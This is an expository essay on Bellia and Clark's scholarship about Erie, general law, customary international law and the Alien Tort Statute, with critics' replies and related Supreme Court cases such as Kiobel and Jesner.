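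Bellia and Clark had already argued in "General Law in Federal Court" (2013) that *Swift v. Tyson* (1842) and *Erie* were both right for their time. Their history differs from the one lawyers often give, in which *Swift* gave federal judges a broad power to make commercial law and *Erie* took it away. In 1842, they argue, the states themselves applied general commercial law, so a federal court that used it was following the states. Over the next decades, state courts came to treat commercial law as their own local law, while federal judges extended general law to more subjects. By 1938 federal judges were overriding the states without any authority from the Constitution or Congress.

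In *Erie and the Constitution's Constraints on General Law*, Bellia and Clark use this history to argue against the movement to revive general law. They accept that federal courts may apply general law if a state has adopted it, Congress has authorized it or the Constitution's structure requires it. The river case fits the last category, because the states are equals and neither could impose its own law on the other. But Bellia and Clark argue that the revivalists confuse these limited uses with a general power to displace state law, and that such a power would bypass the procedures for making federal law.

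Other opponents of a revival give different reasons. Goldsmith and Bradley (2026), in *General Law Revivalism and the Problem of 1938*, say early federal courts routinely used general law, on subjects from torts to procedure, until the practice became politically fraught and hard to administer. Their account gives general law a broader early role than Bellia and Clark do. Macey, Ramakrishnan and Richardson (2026), in *Against General Law Constitutionalism*, argue that most general law now has no content, because it depended on state courts, legislatures and others to help shape it. Reviving it would mean giving up some of the federal courts' final say over the Constitution.

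Bellia and Clark agree with the revivalists that general law cannot override state law, but the two sides disagree about what a state court does when it announces an unwritten rule. If Pennsylvania's judges were making Pennsylvania law about people who walk beside railroad tracks, a federal court had to follow their rule. But if they were only interpreting a body of law that all the states shared, a federal judge could conclude that they had misread it, and Tompkins could have kept his $30,000 award.

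## The law of nations and the Alien Tort Statute

*Erie* also left federal judges unsure how to treat the law of nations, which they had long applied as general law. In *Bergman v. De Sieyes* (1948), a plaintiff had served legal papers on a French diplomat who was passing through New York. International custom gave diplomats in transit immunity from suit. The federal appeals court treated immunity as a question of New York law and said it would follow whatever New York's judges had decided about international law. Under that approach, each state could decide for itself how to treat foreign diplomats.

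Bellia and Clark have devoted much of their joint work to the question behind this case, which is what force customary international law has in American courts when no statute or treaty covers the point. Ramsey, in *The Constitution’s Text and Customary International Law*, describes the usual hypothetical, in which a state takes away an immunity that international law gives to a powerful and possibly hostile foreign government. If federal courts must follow the state, the state can damage the whole country's diplomacy. But if they can use international law to override the state, they might also use customary human rights law to supervise how states treat their own citizens, or even to overrule Congress.

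Two camps had dominated the debate. Supporters of the "modern position" hold that all customary international law is federal law that overrides state law. "Revisionists" hold that it becomes federal law only when Congress or the treaty makers adopt it.

### Three bodies of law

In "The Federal Common Law of Nations," published in the *Columbia Law Review* in January 2009, Bellia and Clark took neither side. They started from the powers that the Constitution gives to Congress and the president over war, diplomacy and the recognition of foreign governments. In the eighteenth century, a country had just cause for war if another country violated certain of its rights, known as "perfect rights." A judge who ignored those rights could therefore start a conflict that only Congress had the authority to start. Young (2009), in *Historical Practice and the Contemporary Debate over Customary International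 Law*, praised how carefully they had gathered the old cases. He questioned their reading of those cases, according to Legal History Blog's *The history of the Law of Nations in U.S. Courts* (2009).

*The Law of Nations and the United States Constitution* (2017) extends the argument, contending that the law of nations had three main branches and that the Constitution deals with each differently.

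The law merchant covered commercial dealings. In *Swift v. Tyson*, for example, the Supreme Court used general commercial law to decide whether the holder of a bill of exchange had given value for it by taking it in payment of an old debt. The Constitution contributed mainly by letting federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states or countries, which protected outside merchants from local bias. Since *Erie*, federal courts have applied state law in such cases.

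The law maritime covered shipping and trade at sea. In *Southern Pacific Co. v. Jensen* (1917), the Supreme Court set aside a New York workers' compensation award to the family of a dock worker who died unloading a ship there. The Court read the Constitution's grant of admiralty jurisdiction as making maritime law federal, so maritime law can override state law.

The Supreme Court has never definitively settled the status of the law of state-state relations, the branch that covered how sovereigns treated one another. In *Why Federal Courts Apply the Law of Nations* (2018), Bellia and Clark use *United States v. Pink* (1942) to show how they think it works. The Soviet Union had nationalized a Russian insurance company with a branch in New York. After paying the branch's domestic creditors, a New York official still held more than $1 million. The Soviet government assigned its claim to the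 United States in 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt recognized that government. New York's courts refused to honor the confiscation, but the Supreme Court reversed them. It reasoned that by recognizing the Soviet government, the president had agreed to stop questioning its past acts, and that a state could not reject that policy.

On this account, the federal court in *Pink* applied the law of nations to protect a decision that belonged to the president. The same reasoning limits what courts may do to foreign governments. When Cuba nationalized sugar companies that Americans partly owned, the owners argued that Cuba had violated customary international law. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument. Bellia and Clark conclude that courts must respect the traditional rights of recognized governments and leave it to Congress and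 the president to seek redress for those governments' wrongs.

Modern human rights law fits none of the three branches. It governs how a state treats its own people on its own territory, which the eighteenth-century law of nations left to each sovereign. Bellia and Clark argue that Congress or the treaty makers can bring such rules into federal law, but that the Constitution does not do so automatically. A favorable review, Law & Liberty's *An Originalist Reading of the Law of Nations*, concludes from this that without a treaty or statute, American judges have no basis for vindicating the human rights of foreigners in their home countries. Since 1980, however, lawyers had been arguing in court that the Alien Tort Statute provided that basis.

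### A statute from 1789

The Alien Tort Statute was part of the act that set up the federal courts. It let district courts hear "all causes where an alien sues for a tort only" if the tort violated the law of nations or a US treaty. The text requires a foreign plaintiff but does not specify the defendant's nationality.

Hardly anyone used the statute for almost two centuries. Then, in *Filartiga v. Pena-Irala* (1980), a federal appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue a Paraguayan police officer over a killing by torture in Paraguay. Other foreigners brought similar cases. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), where one Mexican citizen had sued another over an arbitrary detention, the Supreme Court narrowed the statute. It allowed claims only under international rules about as definite and widely accepted as the rules against three offenses the English jurist William Blackstone had listed: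 violating safe conducts (official promises of protection to travelers), infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

In *The Alien Tort Statute and the Law of Nations*, Bellia and Clark (2011) argue that both courts misread the statute. In their view, it originally covered only suits against US citizens, but for any intentional tort involving force against a foreigner's person or personal property.

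Their argument begins with the duties of nations in 1789. If an American attacked a British subject, the United States had to punish the attacker, hand him over or make him pay compensation. Otherwise, it became responsible for the attack and Britain had just cause for war. The new country was weak, and some states obstructed British creditors or failed to punish violence against British subjects. Britain refused to give up its forts in the Northwest and linked the refusal to the treatment of loyalists.

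The next step in the argument is that the 1789 act left a gap. Federal circuit courts could hear suits between foreigners and Americans only if more than $500 was at stake. If a Boston sailor beat up a visiting English merchant and the injuries were worth $200, the circuit court could not hear the merchant's suit. Congress had not yet passed a federal criminal code, and a Massachusetts jury might side with the sailor. The Alien Tort Statute had no minimum, so the merchant could sue in federal court, and Britain could no longer say that the United States had denied him justice.

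The United States had no duty to redress wrongs that foreigners did to each other abroad, and by judging such disputes it might have intruded on another country's sovereignty. Bellia and Clark cite *Brinley v. Avery* (1786), in which a Connecticut court declined to hear a contract dispute that had arisen in Nova Scotia between two British subjects. They also rely on Article III, which extends federal jurisdiction to disputes between Americans and foreigners, but not to disputes between two foreigners as such.

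The account of the $500 gap is persuasive because it explains why Congress would have wanted a separate provision for torts. The evidence that Congress meant to exclude foreign defendants is thinner. The Connecticut court gave no reasons beyond accepting the defendant's plea, and the case was about a contract. Foreigners also rarely used the statute, which leaves little early practice to test the theory against. Bellia and Clark suggest that few plaintiffs needed the statute because state courts became fairer to foreigners over time.

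### Kiobel and Jesner

Bellia and Clark took the argument to the Supreme Court in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), in which Nigerians accused foreign oil companies of helping Nigeria's government commit human rights abuses. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, they also posted an essay arguing that the justices should not reach the merits because federal courts had no jurisdiction over the case. Their supplemental brief supported the companies but did not adopt every argument in their favor. Courts normally presume that a statute does not apply to conduct abroad. Bellia and Clark said that this presumption was irrelevant to a statute that only gives courts jurisdiction, and that the relevant question was who was suing whom.

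The companies won, but the Court did nearly the reverse of what the brief proposed by applying the presumption and not adopting the rule about citizenship. If an American company's guards beat a villager in Nigeria, for example, Bellia and Clark's reading would allow a suit, while the Court's approach would normally bar it unless the claim had a strong enough connection to the United States.

The argument got a better reception in *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018). About 6,000 foreign nationals were among the plaintiffs, who accused a Jordanian bank of knowingly financing terrorist attacks, partly through its New York branch. At oral argument in October 2017, Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the theory that the defendant had to be a US citizen. Bellia and Clark defended the theory that month in *Justice Gorsuch is Right* (2017), published on the legal website Lawfare.

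The Court ruled 5–4 for the bank, but on a different ground. The majority held that foreigners cannot use the statute to sue foreign corporations (Sharma 2018, *Summary*). Justice Anthony Kennedy based his opinion on judicial restraint in foreign affairs and did not say that every defendant must be American. Gorsuch argued for that requirement in a separate concurrence, and also argued that judges should not create new rights to sue under the statute. Justice Clarence Thomas joined Kennedy's opinion in full and also wrote that he agreed with Gorsuch on both points. Two justices therefore endorsed the citizenship rule, which is not part of the holding.

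Notre Dame Law School (2018) reported that Gorsuch quoted the 2011 article and that he had cited Bellia in another opinion the week before. The earlier opinion was his concurrence in *Sessions v. Dimaya*, a case about whether a deportation law was too vague to enforce. Gorsuch argued that civil defendants at common law, like criminal ones, were entitled to a specific statement of the case against them. He cited Bellia's 2004 article on the cause of action to support the point that a civil suit began with a detailed writ.

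### The case against the citizenship rule

William Dodge, a law professor whose brief on the statute's history the Supreme Court relied on in *Sosa*, replied to the Lawfare post in Just Security with *The Original Meaning of the Alien Tort Statute*. He asked why Congress specified that the plaintiff had to be an alien if the defendant's citizenship was too obvious to mention. On Bellia and Clark's theory, a tort that violated the law of nations implied both facts. Their 2011 explanation of the statute's purpose does not really answer his question.

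Dodge's main historical evidence is an assault in Philadelphia in 1784 on François Barbé-Marbois, the secretary of the French legation. France's ambassador complained to Congress that the assault violated the law of nations, and a Pennsylvania court convicted the attacker on that basis. The attacker, however, was a French adventurer, not an American. Bellia and Clark respond that Congress dealt with such attacks elsewhere, by giving the Supreme Court jurisdiction over ambassadors' cases in 1789 and making assaults on them a crime in 1790. Dodge answers that grants of jurisdiction often overlap. His argument is stronger here because Article III separately covers cases affecting ambassadors, so the constitutional limit on suits between foreigners would not have stopped Congress from including a case like this one in the statute.

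Bellia and Clark have a stronger argument about a 1781 resolution in which the Continental Congress asked the states to punish offenses against the law of nations and to let injured people sue. Dodge says the resolution listed safe conducts, ambassadors and treaties, much as Blackstone had, and did not cover violence in general. But the text that Bellia and Clark reproduce has a fourth item, "acts of hostility" against people from friendly nations, and describes the listed offenses as only the most obvious ones. That supports their view that the founders were worried about ordinary violence too. Dodge acknowledges that the committee behind the resolution wrote about offenses by "a citizen of the United States," but points out that Congress left this phrase out of the statute.

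The two sides even disagree about the defendant's nationality in one of the few early cases, *Bolchos v. Darrel* (1795). A French privateer sued a man who, on behalf of a British mortgage holder, had seized enslaved people from a captured Spanish ship. Dodge counts the defendant as a foreigner, while Bellia and Clark call him "apparently" a US citizen. The judge named admiralty law as another basis for jurisdiction, so the case would be weak evidence either way.

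Article III raises a harder problem because it covers cases arising under "the Laws of the United States," a phrase that Dodge argues included the law of nations in 1789. On that reading, two foreigners could sue each other in federal court. He cites drafts of the Constitution and statements made during ratification. Bellia and Clark reply that the law of nations was general law, not federal law, and that the Supreme Court ruled in 1812 that federal judges could not create common-law crimes. But that ruling came 23 years after the statute, and by their own account officials had argued sharply in between about whether federal courts could apply a national common law. It is therefore hard to be confident about what Congress assumed in 1789.

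Dodge also noted that accepting the whole theory means letting foreigners sue American individuals and companies for all acts of violence, not only for the few serious offenses that *Sosa* allows, and that Gorsuch might not welcome this result.

### The Georgetown symposium

In November 2017 the *Georgetown Law Journal* held a conference on the book. Justice Samuel Alito and four appeals judges, including Brett Kavanaugh, discussed it on a panel, and eight scholars contributed to the papers that followed in 2018.

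Golove and Hulsebosch made the broadest attack in *The Law of Nations and the Constitution*. They argued that the founders widely agreed that the law of nations was the law of the land and bound the states, the courts and the president. Some founders thought it bound Congress too. On this view, judges applied the law of nations because it was law, and did not need to base their decisions on the president's power to recognize governments. They wrote that recognition did matter to the founders, but as a status the United States had to earn by keeping its obligations.

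Bellia and Clark devoted most of their reply to this paper. They accused Golove and Hulsebosch of confusing "the law of the land," an English phrase for all the law in force, with "the supreme Law of the Land," the Constitution's term for law that overrides state law. The Constitution gives that status to itself, to federal laws made under it and to treaties. Every state had adopted the English common law, which included the law of nations, so it was natural to call the law of nations part of the law of the land without meaning that it was supreme. Golove and Hulsebosch accepted that the law of nations is not among the "Laws" made under the Constitution, and Bellia and Clark asked which other words could have made it supreme.

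This is a strong textual answer, but it does not account for all the evidence. In 1793 Chief Justice John Jay told a grand jury in Virginia that the laws of the United States were of three kinds: treaties, the laws of nations, and the Constitution and statutes. Bellia and Clark suggest that "the United States" was still a plural, so Jay may have meant law that the states had in common. That reading is strained, since everything else on Jay's list was federal.

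Both sides also say that *The Nereide* (1815) supports them. An American privateer had captured an English ship carrying a neutral Spaniard's goods. The captors argued that the Court should let them keep the goods because Spain would have kept American goods in the same situation. Chief Justice Marshall refused. He wrote that retaliation was for the government to decide, and that until Congress acted the Court had to follow the law of nations, "which is part of the law of the land." Golove and Hulsebosch emphasize the last phrase. Bellia and Clark ask why, if the law of nations was supreme, the Court enforced Spain's rights but not those of the United States. Golove and Hulsebosch say that retaliation was a question of policy, which Bellia and Clark think is close to their own view.

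The two accounts would often lead a court to the same result, but they differ when the president wants to break a customary rule. Golove and Hulsebosch think the founders meant to prevent this, while Bellia and Clark think the Constitution leaves compliance to the political branches. The early cases do not settle this disagreement. Bellia and Clark admit that the courts did not discuss the division of powers in most of them, and argue only that the decisions are consistent with it.

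Ramsey agreed with Bellia and Clark that the law of nations was not supreme, but thought this counted against their theory too. The framers had seen states violate both treaties and unwritten international law, yet they made only treaties supreme. He concluded that courts could use the unwritten law when nothing else governed a case, but that state law could override it, so the foreign government in his hypothetical would lose its immunity. Ramsey also found that the early decisions Bellia and Clark cite did not use the law of nations to override state law.

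Bellia and Clark did not answer Ramsey separately, although some of their reply to Golove and Hulsebosch applies to his argument. Cases about foreign states' rights came up mostly in admiralty, where federal courts had exclusive jurisdiction, and state courts applied the same general law, so conflicts with state law were rare. This explains why the evidence is missing but does not supply it. Ramsey still considered their theory perhaps the best account of modern decisions such as *Sabbatino*, so he objects to the history more than to the results.

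Lee (2018), in *The Law of Nations and the Judicial Branch*, objected to the modest role the book gives judges. He counted nine grants of judicial power in Article III and argued that eight involved the law of nations. He wrote that the founders expected federal courts to help make foreign policy, especially by deciding cases about war at sea. In his view, early judges deferred to foreign governments because the United States was weak and needed peace, a situation that has since changed. He added that the law between states has also changed and now recognizes human rights claims against governments.

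Bellia and Clark again gave no separate answer, but they had described the courts' role as "important, though secondary." They pointed out that the Constitutional Convention gave Congress the power to "define" offenses against the law of nations after Gouverneur Morris warned that this law was often too vague to serve as a rule. They also argued that recognition still limited courts in the twentieth century, when most violations no longer justified war, so the founders' military weakness cannot be the whole explanation. They said the framers could not have designed the Constitution to adopt human rights rules that did not yet exist. Lee would presumably reply that the framers knew custom could change.

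### Two articles due in 2027

Notre Dame Law School lists two more articles by Bellia and Clark on these questions for 2027, including one in the *Texas Law Review* on the *Charming Betsy* canon and customary international law. This rule for reading statutes takes its name from an 1804 case about a Danish subject's ship that the navy had seized under a law against trade with France. Marshall wrote that courts should never read a statute to violate the law of nations "if any other possible construction remains." Bellia and Clark have already defended the rule as a way to keep judges from starting conflicts that Congress did not clearly choose.

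The other article, "Foreign Sovereign Immunity, Political Branch Primacy, and Judicial Restraint," is due in the *George Washington Law Review*. The classic case on that subject is *The Schooner Exchange v. McFaddon* (1812). France had seized a ship from two Americans and turned it into a warship. When it came to Philadelphia, they sued to get it back. A federal statute gave the trial court general power over maritime cases, but Marshall held that such broad wording was not enough to remove a foreign warship's customary immunity. A 1976 statute now contains most of the law on suing foreign governments, but some immunities, including many that protect individual foreign officials, still depend on unwritten law.
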